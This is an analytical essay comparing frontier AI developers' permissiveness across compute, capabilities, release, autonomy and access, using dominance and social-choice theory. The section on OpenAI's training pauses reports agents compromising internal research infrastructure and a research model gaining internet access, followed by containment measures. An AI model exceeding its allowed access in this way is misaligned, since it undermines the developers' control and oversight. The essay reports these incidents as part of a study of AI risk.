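Anthropic told US regulators that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. These figures measure how much code Claude writes, but not how closely people direct it. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026) gives a closer measure of autonomy, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. The 26% figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

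Google DeepMind found that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. That 88% and Anthropic's 90% could both be true of the same company, because an engineer can direct a change without typing any of it. The two numbers therefore can't show which company gives its models more freedom.

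By OpenAI's measure of working time, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human work by mid-August. Before June, agents had done less work than humans. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a later update in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models.

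None of these figures measure control over resources, which is another kind of autonomy. Google DeepMind's agents now manage part of the company's computing budget and choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026). The company hasn't disclosed how much of the budget they manage. An agent that can spend the budget on experiments it chooses has a freedom that a coding assistant lacks, even if the assistant writes far more code.

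Customers are also getting agents that act on their own initiative. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports. Meta's competing Muse agent reached more than 10 million people in the US and Canada within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). These figures don't measure how autonomous the agents are, which on the scale by Feng and colleagues would depend on how often they stop and ask for approval.

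### The profiles side by side

The table combines these settings. Where a developer has published no capability target, the capability column gives the nearest evidence. The compute figures are for the largest training run with a public estimate, and the developer's actual largest run may be much larger. "Unknown" means there is no clear public record.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability target | Release breadth | Autonomy granted | Access tiers |
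|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26, Claude Opus 4, speculative; Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Mythos finds and exploits unknown software flaws; Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Hosted; eWeek, June 2026 | Inside: Claude leads 26% of research and development; Reuters, Sept 2026. Customers: Claude Code asks for approval by default; Anthropic, 2026 | Separate vetted groups for hacking and biology; Anthropic, June 2026 |
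| OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25, GPT-4.5, low precision; Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028; OpenAI, Sept 2026 | Main models hosted; Transformer, April 2026. Some smaller ones open; OpenAI, Aug 2025 | Inside: 3.1 agent days per human day; OpenAI, Sept 2026. Customers: Dots can act unprompted; Fortune, Dec 2026 | Vetted users get more help with hacking; Transformer, April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10^25, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, low precision; Epoch AI, mid-2025 | One general system for science and products; Faisal, Nov 2026 | Gemini hosted, Gemma open; Google DeepMind, undated | Inside: people needed for 88% of code changes; Decrypt, Oct 2026. Customers: can build agents on Gemini; Google DeepMind, undated | Fairwind trusted-access programme; Google DeepMind, Oct 2026 |
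| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25, Llama 4 Behemoth, unfinished at the time; Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Catching up with the frontier; Epoch AI, May 2026 | Llama 3.1 open; Solaiman and colleagues, 2025. Muse hosted; CNA, Oct 2026 | Inside: unknown. Customers: Muse personal agent; CNA, Oct 2026 | Unknown |
| xAI | 5 × 10^26, Grok 4; Epoch AI, 2026 | Target unknown; thresholds not binding; Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Grok-2 open; xAI, Aug 2025. Newer models: unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
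| Z.ai | 3.6 × 10^25, GLM-4-Plus, low precision; Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Hacking ability 6–7 months behind closed models; Epoch AI, Oct 2026 | GLM-5.3 open; Epoch AI, Oct 2026 | Inside: unknown. Customers: whoever runs GLM-5.3 decides; Epoch AI, Oct 2026 | None enforceable on GLM-5.3; Epoch AI, Oct 2026 |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25, Mistral Large 2, low precision; Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Unknown | Mistral Large 3 open; Mistral, Dec 2025 | Inside: unknown. Customers: whoever runs Large 3 decides; Mistral, Dec 2025 | None enforceable on Large 3; Mistral, Dec 2025 |
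| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Superintelligence; founding statement, June 2024 | No product; Sutskever interview, Nov 2025 | Inside: unknown. Customers: none; Sutskever interview, Nov 2025 | No users; Sutskever interview, Nov 2025 |

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI serves about a billion people and has published open weights, so it's among the more permissive developers on release. In 2026 it also twice stopped training some of its most advanced models.

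The first pause followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it tightened security and monitoring. On 7 August it added restrictions for one model, Astra, after early evidence that it might have what OpenAI's safety framework calls "critical" cyber capabilities.

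OpenAI also reported that in the week after the August restrictions, the number of GPUs (AI chips) assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the other models had been using about three times as many GPUs as the Astra class, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI was therefore much more cautious with one class of model while using almost as much compute overall. OpenAI similarly notes that compute is flexible and that researchers will find other uses for it.

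In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards that followed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

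Both pauses restricted activity inside the company and left customers' access to existing products unchanged. They were also unusual for the industry. In July the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. OpenAI then paused anyway, without waiting for its rivals. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was meanwhile calling for the whole industry to slow down. The pauses were short, though, and OpenAI kept its target of an automated researcher by 2028.

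### Three developers, compared in pairs

Anthropic, Z.ai and Safe Superintelligence are permissive in very different ways. Anthropic has some of the most capable models, relies heavily on them in its own research, and restricts who can use their most dangerous abilities. Z.ai's models are weaker, but anyone can download GLM-5.3.

Safe Superintelligence said in its June 2024 founding statement that it had "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It planned to improve capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and argued that having no other products would protect it from commercial pressure. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever was less committed to going straight to superintelligence. He thought it was useful for people to see powerful AI, and expected that even a company that went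 straight to superintelligence would release its system gradually.

**Anthropic and Z.ai.** Anthropic appears to be more permissive on training compute. Claude Opus 4's estimated training compute is about four times that of Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, although both models are old and the estimates are rough. Anthropic has also pushed capabilities further, at least in hacking. Z.ai is more permissive on release breadth, and because it published the weights of GLM-5.3, it can no longer control how autonomously that model operates or who gets which level of access. Anthropic gives its models a great deal of autonomy inside the company, but there is no comparable figure for Z.ai.

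**Z.ai and Safe Superintelligence.** Z.ai is more permissive on everything that involves outside users, because Safe Superintelligence had none at the time of Sutskever's interview. Safe Superintelligence's declared target is more ambitious than what Z.ai's models can do today. Neither company's internal autonomy is known, and there isn't enough information to compare their training compute.

Safe Superintelligence has been more cautious about release than Z.ai, but this may leave a larger risk for later. It has exposed the public to nothing, but its original plan would have kept everything internal until the system was extremely powerful, so outsiders would have had no weaker versions to test first. Z.ai can't recall its releases, but anyone can examine them.

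**Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.** Anthropic is again more permissive on release, access and autonomy for customers, and it almost certainly uses more compute. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by November 2025, less than half of what Anthropic spent on cloud computing that year. As Sutskever argued in the interview, a small company can still put a large share of its compute into research, but it can't match a budget that size.

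Developers' capability targets are harder to compare. Safe Superintelligence has publicly committed to building superintelligence. In a report, Anthropic described with concern a future in which AI systems improve themselves, limited only by computing power. It also supported giving the world an option to pause, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Safe Superintelligence is therefore more permissive in its declared aims. But Anthropic's models already lead about a quarter of the company's research, so Anthropic may be closer to such a future than Safe Superintelligence is.

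### Missing and outdated entries

Most of the unknown cells concern what happens inside companies, and they are concentrated among the companies that disclose least. The Future of Life Institute sent developers a survey that included questions on internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but xAI and Mistral did not, and the institute's index doesn't cover Safe Superintelligence. An unknown cell is therefore not a sign of caution, because a developer could give its models complete freedom internally and still look the same in the table as one that barely uses them.

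The companies that do publish figures choose what to measure and when. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that evidence on how far AI automates its own development depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes common measures, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital. If companies all reported measures like these, their figures could be properly compared.

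Even good figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a three-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about eight. Google DeepMind's position also seemed to shift within weeks. Its October report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements may be compatible, since AI can contribute a lot to a model without speeding up the whole research process. But someone who read only the October report would probably have rated Google DeepMind as more cautious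 about internal autonomy than someone who heard its chief in November.

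## When one developer is more permissive than another on every dimension

We can sometimes compare two developers without deciding which dimension matters most. Suppose developer A uses more training compute than developer B, aims for more dangerous capabilities, releases its models more widely, grants them more autonomy and gives more groups of users more access. Then A is more permissive than B, whatever weight we give each dimension. In such a case A dominates B, meaning that A's setting is at least as high as B's on every dimension and higher on at least one.

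Dominance depends only on the order of settings within each dimension. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) makes this point about rankings of countries. The comparison therefore works even though compute is the only one of the five dimensions measured in ordinary numbers.

They also prove that one option ranks above another under every choice of weights only when it dominates the other. Their main example is the Human Development Index, which averages scores for health, education and income. In the 2004 data, Australia's overall score was 0.006 higher than Sweden's, and Ireland's was 0.006 higher than Canada's. Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three dimensions, so no set of weights could put Sweden in front. Canada was ahead of Ireland on health, so moving five percentage points of weight to health from each of the other two dimensions is enough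 to put Canada ahead.

If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. But Anthropic has gone further than Z.ai on hacking capabilities and less far on release breadth, so neither dominates the other. Because dominance leaves some pairs unranked, mathematicians would call it a partial order. Two developers are comparable if one dominates the other.

Showing that one developer dominates another requires comparing them on all five dimensions, while two dimensions are enough to rule dominance out if each developer is more permissive on one of them. Outsiders don't know how much autonomy Z.ai gives its models internally, but the answer couldn't make Z.ai and Anthropic comparable, because each is already more permissive than the other on some other dimension.

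Philosophers disagree about whether it follows that neither company is the more permissive one. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss words such as "healthy", which depend on several qualities. If one person has a better heart and another has better joints, one view is that neither is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden favour the view that one of them is, but that it is vague which, because there are several acceptable ways of combining the qualities. On that view, there could be a most permissive developer even when dominance doesn't pick one out. But this wouldn't help anyone who wanted to find that developer and persuade it to hold back, because it would be vague which developer it was.

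### A leader and an undominated developer

"The most permissive developer" could mean a leader, which is at least as permissive as every other developer on every dimension, or an undominated developer, which no other developer dominates. On a single scale these are the same, apart from ties. With several dimensions, a developer can be undominated without being a leader.

Suppose three developers rank first, second and third on capability, and third, second and first on release breadth. No developer ranks first on both, and all three are undominated, even the middle one, which isn't the most permissive on either dimension. If a fourth developer ranks last on both, the other three all dominate it.

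A group always has at least one undominated developer, even if it has no leader. We can find one by starting with any developer and moving to one that dominates it whenever there is one, until no developer dominates the current one. Each move leads to a more permissive profile, so we never return to an earlier developer, and the search must end because the number of developers is finite.

A leader dominates every developer with a different profile, so only the leader and any developers tied with it are undominated. The number of undominated developers therefore shows how far a group is from having a leader.

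### If the rankings are unrelated

The simplest assumption is that a developer's rank on one dimension is unrelated to its rank on the others, with no ties and every order equally likely. For any two developers, A is then more permissive than B on a given dimension with probability 1/2, and on all five with probability 1/32. B has the same chance. The probability that one of them is more permissive on every dimension is therefore 1/16. For d dimensions, it is 2^(1−d).

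A group of n developers has a leader only if the developer that ranks first on one dimension also ranks first on all the others. The chance of this is 1/n for each of the other d − 1 dimensions, so the chance of a leader is n^(1−d). With six developers and five dimensions, it is 1/6^4, or 1 in 1,296. A complete ranking of all six is far less likely, because six developers can be ordered in 720 ways and the other four dimensions must all match the order on the first. The chance of that is 1/720^4, or about 1 in 270 billion.

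The average number of undominated developers, M(n,d), takes slightly more work. Line the developers up on one dimension, with the most permissive first. Only the k − 1 developers ahead of the one in place k can dominate it, and they already beat it on this dimension. It is undominated if none of them also beats it on all of the remaining d − 1 dimensions. In other words, it must be one of the undominated developers among the first k when only those d − 1 dimensions count. On average M(k,d−1) of the k are undominated, and each is equally likely to be one of them, so the chance is M(k,d−1)/k. Adding up the chances for every place in the line gives

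M(n,d) = M(1,d−1)/1 + M(2,d−1)/2 + … + M(n,d−1)/n

where M(k,1) = 1, because on one dimension only the top developer is undominated. For six developers and two dimensions, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45. Repeating the calculation gives the last column of the table.

| Dimensions | Chance that two developers are comparable | Chance that one of six leads | Average number undominated, out of six |
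|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/36 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/216 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/1,296 | 5.26 |

With five dimensions, an average of about 5.3 of the six developers have no rival that is more permissive on every dimension. For eight developers, the number compared earlier, the average is 6.7, and the chance that one developer is the most permissive on all five dimensions is 1 in 4,096.

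This is an old problem in probability. Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel (1966) studied it for random samples of vectors in *On the distribution of the number of admissible points*. In *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, Ilienko and Jin (2026) let the number of dimensions grow with the number of points and found a threshold number of dimensions, about twice the base-2 logarithm of the number of points. Far enough above this threshold, the chance that any point dominates another falls towards zero as the number of points grows. For six points the threshold is 5.2, so with five dimensions dominance is already close to disappearing. The theorem is about large numbers of points, so it is only a rough guide for six.

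In a larger field, a smaller share of developers would be undominated. The formula gives 44 out of 100, and 157 out of 1,000. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so it is harder to rule any of them out as the most permissive.

Real scales also have ties, which make dominance more likely. Two developers that offer only hosted models tie on release breadth, so that dimension can't prevent either from dominating the other. If they tie on two of the five dimensions, the chance that one dominates the other rises from 1/16 to 1/4. Access tiers make dominance less likely, because some pairs of access schemes can't be ranked, and one dimension that can't be ranked is enough to rule out dominance.

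### If permissive choices go together

The rankings are probably at least somewhat related. Some dimensions, such as capability and autonomy, are linked, and a company with a permissive culture might be permissive about everything.

Suppose that settings follow normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of dimensions, and that each developer's profile is an independent draw. The gap between A and B on each dimension is then the sum of a part shared by all five dimensions and a part specific to that dimension. At a correlation of 0.5, the two parts have equal variance. A is more permissive on every dimension if the shared part favours A by more than any of the five specific parts favours B. The probability of this is 1/6, because it is equivalent to one particular draw being the largest of six independent draws from the same distribution. B has the same chance, so the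 probability that one of the two is more permissive on every dimension is 1/3, more than five times as high as with unrelated rankings.

For other positive correlations there is a general formula, which Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, take from earlier work. If ρ is the correlation, the chance that A is ahead on all d dimensions is the average value of

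Φ(Z√(ρ/(1−ρ)))^d

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. Doubling this for five dimensions gives the following figures, to which the table adds the case of perfect correlation.

| Correlation between dimensions | Chance that two developers are comparable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 71% |
| 1 | 100% |

If developers' choices were perfectly correlated across dimensions, they could all be ranked from most to least permissive. But even at a correlation of 0.9, nearly three pairs in ten can't be ranked, because neither developer is more permissive on every dimension. Whether developers can be ranked therefore depends partly on how strongly their choices are correlated, which is an empirical question.

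In data on countries, the share of comparable pairs depends heavily on which countries are included. Foster and colleagues found that 69.8% of the 15,576 pairs of countries on the Human Development Index were comparable, meaning that one country scored at least as high as the other on all three dimensions. If rankings on the three dimensions were unrelated, the share would be 25%. It is higher because countries with better health also tend to have better education and higher incomes. But among the ten countries with the highest scores, only four of the 45 pairs were comparable. These countries are close together on every dimension, so small differences in opposite directions are common. Similarly, permissive choices might go together across the AI industry as a whole but not help much in ranking the few companies at the frontier.

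Most pairs of developers can also be impossible to compare if just two dimensions rank them in largely opposite orders. Foster and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order on both dimensions minus the share in opposite orders. With only two dimensions and no ties, the share of comparable pairs is (tau + 1)/2. Adding dimensions can't raise that share, so the lowest tau between any two dimensions limits it. If capability and release breadth had a tau of −0.5, at most a quarter of all pairs could be comparable. A negative tau for these two is plausible, because developers have tended to release their more capable models less openly.

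Among Anthropic, Z.ai and Safe Superintelligence, no company is more permissive than another on every dimension. This is weak evidence about the industry, because these three companies are unusually different and three pairs are too few to estimate a correlation.

### Does splitting the dimensions create the problem?

All these figures depend on the number of dimensions, which is partly arbitrary. Release breadth, for example, could be split into weights, code and training data. If rankings on different dimensions are unrelated, each added dimension halves the chance that two developers are comparable. A critic could therefore say that developers are hard to rank only because someone has divided their choices so finely.

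This effect appears in the Environmental Performance Index, which ranks 149 countries and whose data can be grouped into two, six or ten variables. Foster and colleagues found that 47.4% of pairs of countries were comparable with two variables, 4.2% with six and 1.5% with ten, although the underlying data were the same.

But they also show that the number of dimensions isn't the cause. Adding exact copies of a dimension leaves every comparison unchanged. The ten-variable version of the index replaces two of the six variables with three more detailed ones each. If the three variables in each set had moved together perfectly, the figure would have stayed at 4.2%. It fell because some countries did well on one variable in a set and badly on another. Similarly, *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) shows that in optimisation problems with two conflicting objectives,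 adding a third that depends only on those two, and never falls when either of them rises, leaves the set of best trade-offs unchanged.

Splitting a dimension therefore matters only when its parts rank developers differently, and that difference may not be important. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, treat a dimension as a distinct respect in which something can be good or bad and which affects its overall value. By analogy, a choice should count as a dimension of permissiveness only if changing it would change the expected harm while all the other dimensions stayed fixed. Publishing weights and publishing training code probably both qualify, since weights let people run and modify an existing model and code helps them build new ones. The number of cloud platforms that carry a hosted model probably doesn't qualify if the same customers can reach the model anyway.

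This test assumes that a higher setting always adds risk, which isn't guaranteed. In the cybersecurity model by Landolt and colleagues, for example, the embargo was the most cautious policy but not the safest for defenders. Hedden and Muñoz discuss a similar problem with courage, understood as willingness to take risks. More of it is better up to a point, and then it becomes recklessness. They answer that the true dimension is closeness to the right amount. A developer that dominates another is more permissive by definition, but it is more dangerous only if each extra step of permissiveness makes harm more likely or more severe.

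Training compute is the most doubtful of the five dimensions, because it may affect harm only through the capabilities it produces. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, advises analysts to choose criteria that don't directly influence one another. It also advises against dropping a criterion just because it is correlated with another, unless there is a clear causal link. Compute has such a link to capability. The best argument for keeping compute is that the capability dimension covers only what a developer aims for, and a larger training run can produce dangerous abilities that nobody intended and tests may miss.

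If developers' rankings on different dimensions were unrelated, leaving out compute would raise the chance that one of two developers is more permissive than the other on every dimension from 1/16 to 1/8. Out of six developers, the average number for which no other developer is more permissive on every dimension would fall from 5.3 to 4.7. Even without compute, neither Anthropic nor Z.ai would be more permissive than the other on every dimension.

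## Whether the dimensions can be combined into one score

People often make overall comparisons, such as which of two people is healthier, even when neither is ahead in every respect. "More permissive" may work the same way. If so, some rule combines developers' settings on the five dimensions into an overall ranking, and the most permissive developer ranks first.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden analyze such rules using social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. They treat each dimension as a voter. Release breadth, for example, ranks developers from the widest release to the narrowest, as a voter ranks candidates from best to worst. We can then use results about which voting rules are possible to work out which overall comparisons are possible.

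### Arrow's theorem, with dimensions as voters

The best-known of these results is the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. As D'Ambrosio and Hedden adapt it, a rule for combining dimensions should meet six conditions:

- The rule uses only the order of developers on each dimension. It ignores how far apart they are, and it can't compare a gap on one dimension with a gap on another.
- It ranks every pair of developers, allowing ties, and the ranking is consistent: if A is at least as permissive as B, and B as C, then A is at least as permissive as C.
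- It works for any combination of settings that developers might choose.
- If A is higher than B on every dimension, A is higher overall.
- Whether A ranks above B depends only on the settings of A and B, and not on those of a third developer.
- No single dimension always decides the order of two developers that differ on it.

Arrow proved that with three or more developers, no rule for combining the dimensions can meet all six conditions. It is easy to meet five. For example, a ranking by training compute alone breaks only the last condition. On the 2025 estimates, that ranking would make xAI the most permissive developer, regardless of who was allowed to use its models or for what purpose.

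If all six conditions applied to "permissive", we could say that one developer is more permissive than another on release or on compute, but never overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find such incoherence implausible for most words, because people use "healthy" and "intelligent" without much trouble. They conclude that at least one condition must fail. They consider the fourth almost indisputable and would also rather keep the last two.

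Weakening the third condition may not help, because impossibility results survive under several weaker versions of it. The condition looks easier to give up than the other two because a rule need not handle cases that never arise. For example, hardly anyone combines brilliant verbal intelligence with terrible spatial reasoning, so a rule for ranking people by intelligence could ignore that case. A rule for ranking AI developers can't ignore such mixed profiles, because actual developers already differ in opposite directions on different dimensions. That leaves the first two conditions, and a small example shows what happens when we drop each of them.

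### A majority of dimensions

Suppose three developers have the following settings, where 3 is the most permissive.

| Developer | Compute | Release | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

One simple rule is to call one developer more permissive than another if it is ahead on more dimensions. B is ahead of A on release and autonomy. C is ahead of B on compute and autonomy. But A is ahead of C on compute and release, so the ranking goes in a circle and no developer is the most permissive. This is Condorcet's paradox, a familiar problem in elections.

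A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, accept that A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Most don't, and accepting it wouldn't show that there is a most permissive developer.

Majority rule also gives every dimension the same importance. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule based on rankings alone that handles every case, treats candidates alike, treats voters alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Fairness is a reason to treat voters alike, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that nobody owes fairness to dimensions, and some may matter more than others.

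Another way to drop the second condition is to rank developers only when one dominates the other. This rule is consistent, but it leaves A, B and C unranked against one another. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suspect that it leaves far more pairs unranked than we do when we use words like "permissive" in ordinary speech.

The economist Amartya Sen studied a variant that counts every unranked pair as tied. Suppose a fourth developer copies A but uses slightly more compute, though not enough to change how it compares with B. The copy is more permissive than A, yet under this rule both are tied with B. If a tie meant equal permissiveness, A and the copy would have to be equally permissive too, so a tie can't mean that here.

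### Adding up numbers

The remaining option is to drop the first condition and treat the settings as numbers. We can then multiply each setting by a weight for its dimension and add up the results. The table shows the totals for three sets of weights.

| Weights on compute, release and autonomy | A | B | C | Most permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | A |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | B |
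| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | C |

Any set of weights gives a complete ranking with no cycles, but different weights can put different developers first. In this example, all three developers score 2 with equal weights. A ranks above B whenever compute has more than a third of the weight, B ranks above C whenever release has more than a third, and C ranks above A whenever autonomy has more than a third.

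Adding the numbers also assumes that they represent more than an order. An ordinal scale, such as the levels of release, gives only the order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful. A ratio scale, such as mass, also has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as much as another. Training compute is on a ratio scale, but release and autonomy are only ordinal, so we could just as well label the highest release level 5 instead of 3. With the first set of weights, B would then score 2.4 and overtake A, which would still score 2.3, even though neither developer had changed.

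If every dimension had a ratio scale, we could multiply the settings instead of adding them, after raising each to a power that reflects its importance. Only percentage differences would then matter, so we could use any units. But a zero on any dimension with a power above zero would make the score zero. If we measured release by the number of outside users, a company with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence in 2025, would score zero however powerful its models were.

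Even with perfect measurements of every dimension, someone would still have to choose the weights or powers used to combine them into one score, and there are infinitely many possible choices.

### Mixing numbers and ranks

Most of the research assumes that all dimensions have the same type of scale, but the dimensions of developers' choices don't. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) examines what happens when the types differ.

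A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya limits how the dimensions can be combined. Suppose that they fall into groups with different types of scale, and that nothing in one group can be compared with anything in another. Suppose also that the rule for combining them meets conditions much like Arrow's, and that tiny changes in settings never overturn a clear ranking. Khmelnitskaya showed that one group must then determine the entire ranking, while the others don't count even as tiebreakers. Overall permissiveness would depend either on compute alone or not on compute at all. If the ordinal dimensions can't be compared with one another either, a single dimension determines the ranking. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* (2004) has a similar result for people's welfare, in which one dimension determines the ranking if the dimensions aren't comparable enough.

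Access tiers are even harder to combine into one score, because the theorem assumes that all the options can at least be ranked on each dimension, and some pairs of access schemes can't be ranked against each other.

Hedden and Nebel describe two quick fixes but like neither. One is to "dumb down" the richer scale by keeping only its order. Grok-3's estimated 22-fold lead over GPT-4 in training compute would then count for no more than a lead of 1%, and Arrow's problem would return.

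The other is to "smart up" the poorer scales, for instance by giving each developer a point for every rival it beats on a dimension. Suppose P is ahead of Q on release and autonomy, and Q is ahead of P on compute. P scores 2 points and Q scores 1, so P ranks as more permissive. Then two new developers enter, with narrower release and less autonomy than either, and with compute between P's and Q's. P's total rises to 6 and Q's to 7, so Q now ranks as more permissive, even though neither P nor Q has changed.

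Another way to avoid the problem is to let small changes have large effects. We could rank developers by release first and use compute only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. The slightest difference in release would then outweigh any difference in compute, which Hedden and Nebel consider too extreme for most concepts.

Hedden and Nebel prefer to question what the theorem assumes about numbers. The theorem requires the ranking to stay the same whenever someone doubles every figure on a ratio scale. But every compute figure could double for two different reasons. Someone may have started counting in units half the size, in which case the ranking should obviously stay the same. Or every developer may have used twice as much compute, which might affect how much differences in compute matter compared with differences in release. The standard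 mathematics treats these cases alike because it uses numbers without units. They instead use quantities that include their units, such as 5 kilograms rather than 5. A change of unit then leaves the quantity the same, and there is no longer a good reason to require the ranking to stay the same when the quantities themselves change.

This avoids the theorem's conclusion, but Hedden and Nebel don't propose a method of ranking, and they doubt that one method suits every concept. "More permissive overall" can therefore make sense for dimensions as different as compute and release, but the weights have to come from another source.

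### No fact, or a vague fact

If many sets of weights are acceptable and none is uniquely correct, we could call the ranking of A, B and C incomplete, or complete but vague.

In D'Ambrosio and Hedden's account, a comparison is vague if there is more than one acceptable rule for making it, and incomplete if the rules leave some pairs unranked. If dominance were the only acceptable rule, it would be definitely true that none of the three developers is the most permissive. With weighted sums, every rule ranks all three, but the rankings differ from rule to rule.

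A statement is determinately true if it is true under every acceptable rule. In the example, some developer comes first or ties for first under any weights, so it is determinately true that at least one of the three is the most permissive or tied for most permissive. But if all weights are acceptable, this isn't determinately true of A, B or C individually, so there is no definite answer about which developer it is.

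The case for vagueness rests on gradual series. Suppose a line of developers all use more compute than B, and each releases its models slightly more widely than the one before. The first is clearly less permissive than B overall, and the last is clearly more permissive, but nobody can say where the answer changes. Nobody can say where "tall" starts to apply in a line of people of gradually increasing height, either. Someone who believes in incompleteness could reply that the developers in the middle of the line are neither more nor less permissive than B. But it would be just as hard to say where that middle part begins and ends, so this reply doesn't remove the vagueness.

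Even if the weights are vague, people may agree on some comparisons. If everyone accepted that compute should have less than a third of the weight, B would rank above A under every acceptable set of weights, so A could not be the most permissive. Sen proposed rankings of this kind, which order a pair only when every acceptable method orders it the same way. People who disagree about the exact weights may still be able to rule out some developers as the most permissive, including some that no other developer dominates.

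### Weighting each choice by the harm it could do

A natural way to choose the weights is to count each choice by how much it adds to expected harm, since people want to know which developer is most permissive mainly because permissive choices can do harm. Expected harm is the sum of each possible bad outcome's probability times its severity. Each developer's profile then gets one score, so all the developers can be ranked on a single scale.

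This is a strong reply, because expected harm is a common unit, so it doesn't matter that compute has a ratio scale and release doesn't. We would need to estimate only how much harm each step in release adds, not the distance between levels. Dividing release into finer dimensions wouldn't change the total harm, and compute wouldn't count twice if it mattered only through capability. The method can also account for how dimensions combine. Publishing a model's weights, for example, may do almost no harm if the model is weak but a great deal if it is very capable. And in the original model of the unilateralist's curse, each actor already reduces an initiative to a single value, so anyone who accepts that model can hardly object to doing the same for a profile.

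On this view, disagreements about weights needn't involve vagueness. The expected harm could have a correct value that nobody knows, just as nobody in the model knows the true value V∗.

The ranking would measure danger, though, which isn't quite the same as permissiveness, because the most cautious choice isn't always the safest, as with the embargo in the cybersecurity model. Such a ranking may be enough for someone who only wants to reduce harm.

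A bigger difficulty is that developers disagree about expected harm. If each of the three developers in the example holds back most on the dimension it considers most dangerous, each will also give that dimension the most weight. A is most cautious about autonomy, so it weights compute, release and autonomy at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It scores itself at 1.7, B at 2.1 and C at 2.2. B worries most about compute and uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while C worries most about release and uses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. B and C also give themselves the lowest score. Each developer sincerely concludes that it is the least permissive of the three, so each would think that a request for the most permissive developer to hold back was meant for someone else.

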